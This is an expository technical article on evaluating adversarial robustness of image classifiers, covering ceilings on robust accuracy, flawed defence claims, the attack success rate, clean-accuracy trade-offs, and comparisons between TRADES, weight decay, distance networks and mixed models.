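| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figures leave out three training images. Two of them are copies of the same picture with different labels, so no classifier can get both right, even without an attacker. The conflict graph can therefore also reveal labelling mistakes.

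Only conflicts between two test images can put a ceiling on test accuracy. If a test image conflicts only with a training image, the classifier can misclassify the training image without lowering its test score. Yang and colleagues do not give a separate figure for pairs of test images, but Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, measured the smallest distance between differently labelled images across CIFAR-10's training and test sets combined. It is 0.211765, or 54/255, so differently labelled test images are at least that far apart and cannot conflict at a bound below 27/255.

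At 8/255, the conflict graph of CIFAR-10 therefore has no lines, and the ceiling on robust accuracy is 100%. A false claim of 99% would be consistent with this ceiling, although the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench is 73.71%. An attack that replaces an image with one from another class cannot succeed either, because it needs a change of at least 54/255.

Passing this check at 8/255 is therefore very weak evidence of robustness. The undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy would still score 94.78% if the attacker could only substitute images of other classes.

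Replacement could still succeed if the model mislabels a near copy from the same class, since the separation figures cover only images with different labels. This is a reason to search by the model's labels instead of the dataset's. The clipped version can also find errors at 8/255, and any it finds are real. But it chooses its direction without any information about the model, so its failure to find any is weak evidence of robustness.

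The distances are large partly because the L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single value. Two pictures that look almost the same are far apart if one of their 3,072 values differs greatly. On CIFAR-10, replacement becomes possible only when the bound is too large to count as small. According to Carlini and colleagues, noise of size 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

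The result also depends on which images the evaluator includes. Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes, cats and horses, and found no conflicts up to a bound of 0.2. With all ten classes and the whole training set, conflicts start at about half that bound, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a close pair. Even so, a few conflicts would barely lower the ceiling, since one conflicting pair among 10,000 test images lowers it by 0.01 percentage points.

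### Impossible claims at larger bounds

At a bound of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image plain grey, and the ceiling falls to 10% for ten equally common classes. The conflict graph joins each image to every image of the other classes, so the largest set without a conflict is all the images of one class. On MNIST, where some digits are slightly more common than others, the ceiling is the share of images that show the most common digit.

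In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper on a defence called Sabre that claimed accuracy several times this ceiling. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points out that a graph in the Sabre paper shows more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a bound of 0.5. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), he gave GPT-4 a checklist for robustness evaluations and a screenshot from the Sabre paper. Its response put the accuracy at about 92.66% and used the grey image to explain why such a result is impossible.

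If an attack gives an impossible result at a large bound, readers also have reason to distrust its results at a small one. The Sabre paper claimed that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. When Carlini corrected a fault in the evaluation code, the defence's accuracy at that bound fell to 0%. Readers can't spot an impossible result at a large bound if a paper tests only at 8/255, so Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy at increasing bounds until accuracy reaches zero.

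Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1.0 lets an attack change any image into any other. Robust accuracy at that bound must be zero unless the model gives every possible image the same label. Yet a defence paper accepted by the same conference in 2023 reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time at a bound of 2.5.

The 2023 paper also claimed robustness on MNIST against an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of the pixels with anything. Carlini notes that almost every MNIST digit lies entirely within that area and that the margins are black. The attacker can therefore copy the centre of a 0 onto a picture of a 7, which turns it into a picture of a 0.

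Some robustness claims can be shown to be impossible without a second image. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, but on a dataset of spoken words, the Sabre paper reported 83.57% accuracy without an attack and 95.68% under PGD with 20 steps. Sabre's designers replied that their defence removes noise from the input and so makes the model more accurate. Carlini answered that, in that case, an attack that returns the input unchanged would be stronger than any of the attacks in their paper.

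## Can a model look robust because it is less expressive?

A classifier that labels every image "dog" is robust but useless. No attack, however strong, can change its answer, but its clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 are both only 10%, because one in ten test images shows a dog. A model that generally responds less to its input is somewhat closer to this constant classifier, and may look more robust for that reason alone.

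### The attack success rate

Some papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and usually count only the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. With $C$ as the clean accuracy and $R$ as the robust accuracy, the attack turns a share $C-R$ of all images from right to wrong, so the success rate is

$$S=\frac{C-R}{C}=1-\frac{R}{C}.$$

The constant classifier has $S=1-10/10=0$, the best possible score for a defence. The measure can also rank two less extreme models in the wrong order.

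| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant classifier | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Model A | 95% | 38% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Attacks succeed less often against model B, but it classifies only 30% of images correctly under attack, compared with 38% for model A. The attack success rate excludes images that a model misclassifies without an attack. If model A misclassified 45 of its 57 vulnerable images even without an attack, its robust accuracy would stay at 38%, but the attack success rate would fall from 60% to 24%.

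### Natural error and boundary error

Robust accuracy does count those images. The share of images on which a model fails under attack is the sum of two errors:

$$\underbrace{1-R}_{\text{robust error}}=\underbrace{(1-C)}_{\text{natural error}}+\underbrace{(C-R)}_{\text{boundary error}}.$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of images that the model gets right but that have a boundary between two labels passing through the ball around them. The attack success rate is the boundary error divided by the clean accuracy $C$, so it doesn't count the natural error.

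This decomposition comes from TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, describe it as an attempt to reduce both errors at once. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, TRADES searches the ball for an image $x'$ whose output differs from the output for $x$, then minimises

$$L(f(x),y)+\tfrac1\lambda L(f(x),f(x')).$$

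The first part rewards correct answers, and the second rewards giving $x$ and $x'$ the same answer. A constant, fully confident output would reduce the second part to zero, so only the first part keeps the model from becoming a constant classifier.

Making a model smoother can lower its error under attack while raising its error on clean images. In a simple example, each of eight images has a single grey value, which an attacker may change by up to eight levels. The dogs have values of 20, 40 and 60, and the cats have values of 50, 100, 120, 140 and 160.

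| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes at 45, 55 and 80 | 100% | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Label changes at 80 only | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Always "cat" | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |

The most flexible classifier labels every image correctly, but the attacker can push the images at 40, 50 and 60 across a boundary. Removing two of the boundaries makes the classifier mislabel the cat at 50 and protects both neighbouring dogs from the attack. Removing the last boundary only adds errors. Some loss of flexibility therefore helps here, but losing more cancels the benefit.

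The data make this trade-off unavoidable because the cat at 50 is no more than twice the bound away from two dogs. In CIFAR-10, no two images with different labels are that close at a bound of 8/255, so a model that loses clean accuracy there loses it because of its design or training.

### What each explanation predicts

A less expressive model may look more robust because the success rate is misleading, because the model really is less sensitive, or because its gradients are masked. Measuring both clean and robust accuracy and running a stronger attack can usually distinguish these explanations, although more than one may apply to the same model.

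| Explanation | Clean accuracy | Measured robust accuracy | Effect of a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading success rate | Falls | Stays the same or falls | Does not restore the lost accuracy |
| Real insensitivity that also removes useful distinctions | Falls | Rises | The gain survives |
| Masked gradients | May hardly change | Rises | The gain shrinks or disappears |

Saturated and quantised models are at particular risk of masked gradients. Quantised models round their internal values to a few levels, which removes the gradient, as thermometer encoding does.

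An early version of the defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* shows how a hard choice inside a model can make the model look more robust than it is. This version took the labels that an ordinary classifier predicted for a batch of images, averaged the internal features of the images with each label, and gave every image the label of the nearest average. It seemed robust, but adversarial examples made for the ordinary classifier also fooled it. The hard choice of label had masked the gradients, and replacing it with a steep, technically differentiable function masked them just as badly.

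Small outputs do not make a model robust. If an attack changes every score half as much, but the gaps between the scores are also half as large, the same attacks succeed. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) make this point in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* about networks without bias terms, where shrinking all the weights by the same factor only rescales the scores. Lower sensitivity prevents errors only if the reduction is large relative to the gaps between scores.

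### Weight decay and small networks

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. Galloway and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, a linear classifier, which had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Let $y$ be +1 or −1 for the two digits and let the classifier decide by the sign of $w^\top x+b$. An attacker who may change each pixel by $\varepsilon$ can lower $y(w^\top x+b)$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier therefore stays correct if

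$$\frac{y(w^\top x+b)}{\|w\|_1}>\varepsilon.$$

Halving $w$ and $b$ leaves this ratio the same, so weight decay can help only by changing the boundary that training finds. A strong penalty makes the boundary depend on images far from it too, rather than mainly on the hard cases near it. The boundary then resembles the one you would get by comparing each image with the average 3 and the average 7.

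FGSM is the strongest L-infinity attack on a linear model, so masked gradients cannot explain the results below. The bound was 0.25.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Published baseline without weight decay | 98.4% | 1% |
| L2 weight decay, starting from the difference of the average digits | 96% | 41% |
| Stronger L2 weight decay, random start | about 96% | 36% |
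| Stronger L1 weight decay, random start | about 96% | 57% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | about 96% | 71% |

Weight decay lowered clean accuracy by about 2.4 points and raised accuracy under attack by between 35 and 56 points. But a classifier that always answers "3" would be about 50% accurate at any bound, which is better than either model with L2 weight decay. An L1 penalty about ten times stronger raised accuracy under attack to 75%, higher than adversarial training achieved. Galloway and colleagues warn against trusting one such score, because a model tuned to one attack may be weak against others.

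On CIFAR-10 they compared a four-layer network with an adversarially trained WideResNet that had about 250 times as many parameters. Weight decay usually raised the small network's accuracy under PGD by three to six percentage points at bounds below 16/255. The WideResNet was more accurate at small bounds, and the small networks overtook it only above 40/255. By 16/255, the small network's accuracy had fallen to about 15%, not far above the 10% that a constant classifier gets. The attack took only 20 steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel no more than 40/255 from its starting point and may have been too short for the larger bounds.

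Weight decay also set some of the small network's first-layer filters to exactly zero, a mild form of pruning. Networks lost accuracy more gradually as the perturbation bound grew if they fitted the data less well, for example because Galloway and colleagues had reduced their internal values to two levels. We would expect this pattern if the networks were really less sensitive to perturbations, but rounding can also mask gradients, and testing with plain PGD cannot show which explanation is right.

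### Nearest neighbours and early stopping

Hagai and Weiss compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with ResNet-18 models trained in several ways. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the closest training image by L2 distance. They made 45 two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, one for each pair of classes. The table gives averages over these tasks, with the constant classifier added for comparison. The L2 bound of 1.74 is the size of a change that moves every pixel value by 8/255.

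| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Boundary error at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy, L2 bound 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.1% | 16.3% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Normal training | 86.0% | 53.5% | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| Normal training, stopped early | 74.3% | 21.1% | 53.2% | 36.0% |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% | 36.7% | 58.5% | 14.1% |
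| TRADES, tuned for each task | 92.7% | 19.3% | 73.4% | 27.9% |

Stopping normal training after 20 passes through the data, with no defence added, lowered clean accuracy by 11.7 points and raised robust accuracy by 20.7 points. Most of that rise only brought the network level with the constant classifier, which it ended up beating by about three points.

The size of this gain is uncertain, because Hagai and Weiss mainly attacked the networks with APGD-CE, which can fail when a network's scores saturate. Normal training also gave lower clean accuracy than TRADES, the reverse of the usual order, so the normally trained networks may have been poorly tuned.

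The nearest-neighbour classifier and TRADES with its recommended settings had almost the same robust accuracy, but the attack caused far more of TRADES's errors. The nearest-neighbour classifier got about a quarter of the images wrong without an attack, and the attack added relatively few errors. TRADES got fewer than 5% wrong without an attack, and the attack made it get another 36.7% wrong.

The L2 results help distinguish a network that responds less to everything from one that is robust to a particular kind of change. Early stopping raised robust accuracy under both bounds, as we would expect if the network responded less to everything. But a general loss of responsiveness cannot explain the results for TRADES with its recommended settings, which gained 26 points at 8/255 and less than one point under the L2 bound, while clean accuracy rose.

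The weak L2 result does not mean that TRADES failed at its task. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, prove that the most robust boundary can depend on the distance measure. In their example, two classes lie on concentric spheres in a space of about $d$ dimensions. The best boundary for L-infinity changes comes closer to the data than the best boundary for L2 changes, by a factor that grows like $\sqrt d$.

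Hagai and Weiss average the two robust accuracies and conclude that adversarial training still performs worse than the simple nearest-neighbour classifier. On CIFAR-10 this average is 55.8% for nearest neighbours and 50.6% for the tuned version of TRADES. A constant classifier would score 50%, less than a point below TRADES, so the average is a poor guide to which classifier is useful. The L2 bound is also more than three times the 0.5 used on RobustBench's L2 leaderboard. Hagai and Weiss themselves do not recommend comparing raw pixels for image classification.

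A nearest-neighbour classifier can store any training set and reproduce its labels, so it doesn't have low capacity. On these tasks it had 100% robust accuracy on the training images. It loses accuracy on new images because pixel distance is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

### Distance networks

A network can also limit its own sensitivity by design. In an L-infinity-distance network, each unit compares its input $x$ with a stored vector $w$ and outputs

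$$u(x)=\|x-w\|_\infty+b.$$

If no input value moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the image's distance from $w$ cannot change by more than $\varepsilon$. For example, an image 88 levels from $w$ will stay between 80 and 96 levels away under an attack of eight levels. The same limit holds after any number of layers, which makes the network 1-Lipschitz. The attacker can therefore lower the correct score by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise a wrong one by at most $\varepsilon$, so the label cannot change if the correct score exceeds every other score by more than $2\varepsilon$.

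This limit does not prevent such a network from fitting the data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, prove that a two-layer network with one hidden unit per image can be robust on an entire dataset if differently labelled images are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Each hidden unit stores one image, and the score for a class is minus the distance to its closest stored image:

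$$g_j(x)=-\min_{i:\,y_i=j}\|x-x_i\|_\infty.$$

The network then acts as a nearest-neighbour classifier and, like the one in Yang and colleagues' proof, may still be inaccurate on images it has not stored.

The networks that Zhang and colleagues actually trained did much worse. The table compares them with ordinary networks trained with interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit can take under attack.

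| Method, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 50.99% | 31.27% | 29.19% |
| Distance network, earlier training method | 56.80% | 37.46% | 33.30% |
| Distance network, new training method | 54.30% | 41.84% | 40.06% |

The two distance networks have the same architecture, so network size cannot explain the difference in their results. With the earlier method, fewer than 2.5% of the training images reached the intended gap between scores, even after 4,000 passes through the data. The new loss function raised certified accuracy by 6.76 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The new network has higher certified and clean accuracy than interval bound propagation, so lost clean accuracy cannot explain its gain in certified accuracy over that method.

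Distance networks also show how the attack success rate can mislead. PGD succeeds on 23% of the images the new distance network classifies correctly, compared with at least 49% for the best-known adversarially trained network of 2018. Yet the older network has higher measured robust accuracy, at 44.04%, and its clean accuracy is 87.14%.

Training a network to withstand larger changes lowers its clean accuracy more. The distance network had 60.61% clean accuracy with a bound of 2/255, but only 48.50% at 16/255. At 2/255, a conventional network with a different certification method reached 78.4% clean and 60.5% certified accuracy, while the distance network's certified accuracy was 54.12%. Strict limits on sensitivity are therefore a poor choice when the attacker can change very little.

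### Why larger networks often do better

Madry and colleagues (2018) found that small networks failed when trained against a strong attack and that larger ones did better, the opposite of what we would expect if low capacity produced robustness. A network has to give the right label throughout the ball around each image, which can require a more complicated boundary than labelling only the images themselves. A network that cannot represent that boundary may fail to learn, or may give up accuracy to reduce the boundary error.

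Galloway and colleagues also saw models of limited capacity fail to converge under strong adversarial training. They still object to the advice to add capacity, because their linear model reached 71% accuracy under FGSM and because larger networks may fit one threat model at the expense of others. But their linear model only had to separate 3s from 7s, which is easy to do with a linear boundary. On CIFAR-10, the network with the highest known robust accuracy is very large, although its large training set also contributed.

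Low capacity is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for high robust accuracy. A small network may still have a low attack success rate because it classifies fewer clean images correctly.

### Two accounts of sensitivity from 2026

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* attributes part of the vulnerability of networks to their last layer. This layer usually scores a class by multiplying the image's features $z$ with a class vector $w$. A distance classifier instead uses $-\|z-w\|_2$. If an attack changes the features by $\delta$, the relative changes in the two scores are

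$$\frac{\|\delta\|\,|\cos\gamma|}{\|z\|\,|\cos\theta|}\qquad\text{and at most}\qquad\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|z-w\|},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $z$ and $w$, and $\gamma$ the angle between $\delta$ and $w$. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the angle between an image's features and the vectors of wrong classes is usually close to 90 degrees. Its cosine is then near zero, which makes the first expression large.

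Relative change in a score is a questionable measure of vulnerability, because labels depend on the differences between scores. If two scores are 5 and 3, raising the first by 1 changes it by 20%. If 100 is added to both scores, the same increase is a change of less than 1%, but every decision stays the same. Distance scores may look less sensitive partly because they include a large amount that is common to all classes.

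On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, using only the plain distance rule lowered a robust network's clean accuracy from 78.5% to 76.5% and its robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%. The finished defence combines class averages from training with averages from the current batch. On four CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points and raised measured robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 points.

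For the leaderboard's top network, clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9% and robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, so natural error grew by 1.8 points and boundary error shrank by 4.1. This is consistent with the network becoming less sensitive to perturbations while losing some clean accuracy, provided that the attack was strong enough. The evaluation used two substitute models and Square Attack to get around masked gradients, but the defence and the test come from the same paper. An image's predicted label may also depend on the other images in its batch, which the usual definition of robust accuracy doesn't account for.

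Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at how many kinds of image a network accepts as examples of a class. They define a class's perceptual manifold as all images to which the network gives that label with more than 90% probability. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 90%. They then estimate the number of dimensions over which the samples spread, using the participation ratio

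$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one principal direction. Equal variance in ten directions and none elsewhere gives 10.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the set of images confidently assigned to a class had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images in a class. The network therefore confidently labels vast numbers of noise images as cats. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with lower-dimensional sets tended to have higher robust accuracy. On this account, a robust network needs to be more selective about which images it labels as cats, which is different from responding less to every change.

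The constant classifier shows that dimension cannot be the whole explanation. If it answers "dog" with full confidence, its manifold for dogs is the entire 3,072-dimensional image space, yet no attack can change its answer. The 90% threshold also makes the measure depend on confidence. Dividing all scores by the same number changes neither the labels nor the robust accuracy, but fewer images then pass the threshold. Robust networks typically give the correct label 60% to 70% probability, even on test images they classify correctly.

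Salvatore and colleagues support their explanation with a simplified model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the maximum, the average squared L2 distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. An attack at 8/255 can move an image a squared distance of only about 3. The model therefore explains why a larger manifold should be closer to other images, but not why it should be close enough for an attack to reach.

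### An artefact or a costly property?

If robust accuracy rises and the rise survives strong attacks, the model really does answer more attacked images correctly. Whether this is worth the lost clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. When a share $a$ of inputs comes from an attacker who succeeds wherever possible, overall accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,C+a\,R.$$

A change that lowers $C$ by $\Delta_C$ and raises $R$ by $\Delta_R$ pays off only if

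$$a>\frac{\Delta_C}{\Delta_C+\Delta_R}.$$

The threshold is $1.8/4.1$, or 44%, for the leaderboard's top network with the distance-based defence, and 36% for early stopping in the two-class tasks. A designer who expects almost every input to be adversarial could reasonably accept either trade-off, but someone sorting holiday photographs probably would not. The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which may be false in a security system.

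If a model is robust because it is less expressive, its robustness is real, but the paper may have explained it wrongly. Suppose that a new layer raises robust accuracy by two points and lowers clean accuracy by three. If stopping the baseline's training earlier has the same effect, the new layer's design doesn't explain the gain. Being less responsive to all input changes is unlikely to explain very high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, since a completely unresponsive model gets only 10%, but it could explain many of the gains of a point or two that defence papers report.

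## How should clean accuracy be reported and matched?

Whether reduced sensitivity explains a small gain depends partly on how much clean accuracy the model lost. To show this loss, papers can report the clean accuracy of the defended model and that of an undefended model with the same architecture and training data. Readers often confuse the two figures.

The defended model's own clean accuracy lets readers convert an attack success rate into robust accuracy, spot impossible claims that $R>C$, and see how close the model is to a constant classifier. Carlini and colleagues list leaving it out among the flaws that can completely invalidate a robustness claim. They also want designers of detectors to show how the rejection threshold affects clean accuracy. If a detector rejects 20% of clean images and the classifier labels 95% of the rest correctly, the system answers 76% of clean images correctly.

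The undefended model's accuracy shows how much the defence lowers clean accuracy. As Bunzel points out, a reader who sees only a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. The undefended model's accuracy can also reveal a poor training set-up. If the undefended network reaches 86% with the paper's code but 96% elsewhere, the defence seems to lower accuracy by only two points because the set-up had already lowered it by ten.

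*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports this cost for its own training method, which lowered clean accuracy by 1.86% on CIFAR-10 and 8.91% on CIFAR-100 compared with ordinary cross-entropy training. A comparison with ordinary training cannot show that a method improves on an earlier defence. That requires comparing the two defences at the same clean accuracy.

### What VanillaBench measures

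Few papers report the clean accuracy of an undefended model, so Bunzel collected it for 186 robust models on RobustBench, 98 of them tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. These 98 have a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. *VanillaBench* subtracts each model's clean accuracy from several reference values, some from the public leaderboards of Papers with Code and others from published results for the same or a similar architecture.

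| Undefended reference, CIFAR-10 | Reference accuracy | Mean gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on the leaderboard | 99.50% | 12.01 |
| Best model by the year of the robust model | 99.50% (median) | 11.92 |
| Median model on the leaderboard | 98.90% | 11.41 |
| Same or similar architecture (96 models) | 96.00% (median) | 7.59 |
| Same architecture only (41 models) | 96.00% (median) | 7.92 |

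More than a third of the 12.01-point mean gap disappears when the architectures are similar, so the larger figure overstates how much clean accuracy the defences lose. One outlier also raises the mean, which would be about 11.6 points without it. This network has 44.73% clean accuracy, the same as the certified five-layer network on the leaderboard, and the largest gap to the best model, 54.77 points. The network is almost certainly missing from the architecture comparison, where the largest gap is 15.76 points.

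The 7.59-point gap is uncertain too, because 55 of the 96 matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel found no published undefended result for the WideResNet-70-16 and used 95.34% from the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The WideResNet-28-10, also smaller, has a reference accuracy of 96.0%, so the substitute probably understates the loss in clean accuracy. The exact matches alone give a similar mean, but for a different set of models.

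Extra training data also hides some of the accuracy lost to the defence. Of the 98 robust models, 26.5% had additional training data, while the reference accuracies for the architectures come from ordinary training, so the comparison measures the loss from the defence minus the gain from the data. Bunzel took the reference values from papers and code collections that may have used different training and evaluation procedures, and proposes evaluating robust and undefended models together under one protocol. The tables are safer to use than the figure captions, one of which states that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy.

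### Comparing whole curves

Most defences have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. In TRADES, this setting is the weight on the penalty for giving an image and its altered version different outputs. Training a model at each of several weights and plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy gives an accuracy-robustness curve. A new method improves the trade-off where its curve lies above the baseline's.

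Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several settings of TRADES and of robust self-training (RST), which minimises a weighted sum of the clean and adversarial losses. They used only labelled data for RST. The robust accuracies below come from PGD with only ten steps, so they may be too high, though Yang and colleagues say a second attack led to similar conclusions.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
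|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| RST, weight 0.5 | 85.11% | 39.58% |
| RST, weight 1 | 84.61% | 40.89% |
| RST, weight 2 | 83.87% | 41.75% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

RST with a weight of 1 and TRADES with a weight of 6 have almost the same clean accuracy, but TRADES is 7.69 points more accurate under attack. A loss of clean accuracy cannot explain a difference of that size.

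The right comparison is with the most robust version of the baseline whose clean accuracy is at least as high as the new model's. Matching clean accuracy alone is not enough, because the baseline may have a poor setting. Suppose a new method reaches 85.0% clean and 46.0% robust accuracy. It beats TRADES with a weight of 1 by more than two points of robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, but TRADES with a weight of 3 is better than the new method on both measures.

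A designer who cannot produce a whole curve can tune one baseline to match the new model's clean accuracy. For example, a baseline might have 86% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and a new model 84% and 53%. Training the baseline against attacks of 10/255 instead of 8/255, while still testing it at 8/255, might bring it to 84% and 52%. The new model's gain in robust accuracy would then be one point instead of three. The designer should choose the training setting on images held out from training, because choosing it on the test set would fit the comparison to the test images.

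The designer could also match clean accuracy by making the baseline narrower, but this is riskier than changing the training bound or the loss weight, which leaves the network's size alone. A smaller network often loses robust accuracy too, so shrinking the baseline until the clean accuracies agree could create a gain that the new method did not produce. A matched comparison also keeps training resources equal.

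### Comparing on shared correct images

Some evaluators compare two models only on the images that both classify correctly without an attack. This can reverse the models' ranking, although it looks fair because both face the same images. In one example, model A classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and model B classifies 70.

| | Number of images | A correct under attack | B correct under attack |
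|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct without an attack | 70 | 42 | 45 |
| Only A correct without an attack | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Neither correct | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the shared images | | 60% | 64% |
| Robust accuracy on all images | | 50% | 45% |

Model B looks better on the shared images because the selection removes the 20 that it gets wrong without any attack. Model A resists attacks on eight of those, but they don't count towards its result. The attack success rate has the same flaw. The shared images also tend to be easy, so both results can be much higher than the models' robust accuracies. Adding a third model changes the selection.

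The comparison still helps show where a gain comes from. Model B resists attacks on three more of the 70 shared images, which robust accuracy alone would not reveal. A paper can report this comparison if it also reports the results for all images.

### Choosing between two models at random

A system that randomly chooses between an undefended model and a robust one for each input can get intermediate results without further training. If it chooses the robust model with probability $p$, its expected clean accuracy is the average of the robust and undefended models' clean accuracies, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$ respectively.

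Let $f_1$ be the undefended model and $f_2$ the robust one, with robust accuracies $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the attacker submits $x'$ in place of image $x_i$, the system answers correctly with probability

$$q_i(x')=(1-p)\,\mathbf{1}[f_1(x')=y_i]+p\,\mathbf{1}[f_2(x')=y_i].$$

The attacker looks for the $x'$ that makes this as small as possible. A single $x'$ has to work against both models, so the attacker can do no better than someone who could choose a separate image for each:

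$$\min_{x'}q_i(x')\ \ge\ (1-p)\min_{x'}\mathbf{1}[f_1(x')=y_i]+p\min_{x'}\mathbf{1}[f_2(x')=y_i].$$

All the minima are over the ball around $x_i$. Averaging over the test set gives

$$R_{\text{mix}}\ge(1-p)R_1+pR_2.$$

Suppose that the undefended model has 96% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and the robust model 85% and 55%.

| Share of inputs sent to the robust model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, at least |
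|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.00% | 0.00% |
| 25% | 93.25% | 13.75% |
| 50% | 90.50% | 27.50% |
| 75% | 87.75% | 41.25% |
| 100% | 85.00% | 55.00% |

These points lie on the line $R=5(96-C)$, with both accuracies in per cent, so robust accuracy falls by five points for each point of clean accuracy gained. At 90% clean accuracy, the mixture reaches at least 30% robust accuracy, so a new model with 90% clean and 28% robust accuracy is no improvement.

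The same test works on the networks that Yang and colleagues trained. RST with a weight of 0.5 reached only 39.58% robust accuracy, below the 45.2% that the line from their undefended network to TRADES with a weight of 6 gives at the same clean accuracy. TRADES with a weight of 1 is also below the line, by 2.3 points, while TRADES with a weight of 3 is 3.7 points above it.

The derivation assumes that the attacker submits the image first and the system then chooses the model, once and independently of the image. If the system based its choice on the pixels, the attacker could keep altering the image until the system chose the undefended model. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, provided that the attacker knows its distribution. But if the attacker can resubmit the same image, the undefended model will eventually receive it, so a deterministic model below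 the line may still be the better choice against such an attacker.

The line is also too high if a weak attack overstates the robust baseline's accuracy, which could make a good new method look bad. The test can't assess a new model with lower clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than the robust baseline, because no mixture of the two baselines gives that combination. Assessing such a model requires a baseline with a stronger defence setting.

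### Combining models by confidence

A random choice between the two models ignores their outputs for the image. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use those outputs to combine a robust and a standard classifier without randomness. They observed that robust classifiers are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The standard classifier can therefore correct the robust one when the robust one has low confidence, and has little influence otherwise.

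The method gives the standard classifier's chosen class a probability of 1, then averages the two models' probabilities with a weight of $\alpha$ on the robust one. If the robust classifier gives the correct class a probability of $p_y$ and its strongest rival $p_j$, the correct class wins whatever the standard classifier answers, provided that

$$\alpha\,p_y>\alpha\,p_j+(1-\alpha),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_y-p_j>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

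In this example, with $\alpha=0.8$, the threshold is 0.25 and both images show a dog.

| | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier, "dog" | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Robust classifier, "cat" | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Standard classifier's answer | dog | cat |
| Combined score, "dog" | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Combined score, "cat" | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The standard classifier corrects the error on the clean image but cannot outweigh the robust classifier on the attacked one. *MixedNUTS* strengthens this effect by transforming the robust classifier's scores before averaging, which makes it less confident in close decisions and more confident in clear ones. The transformation has three parameters, chosen by a search that uses a small number of images.

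| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard component | 98.50% | 0.00% |
| Robust component | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Combined model | 95.19% | 69.71% |

A random mixture of these two components with 95.19% clean accuracy would guarantee about 45% robust accuracy. The combined model's robust accuracy is almost 25 points higher, so it clearly improves on a random choice. Compared with the robust component alone, it gains 1.92 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.36 points of robust accuracy.

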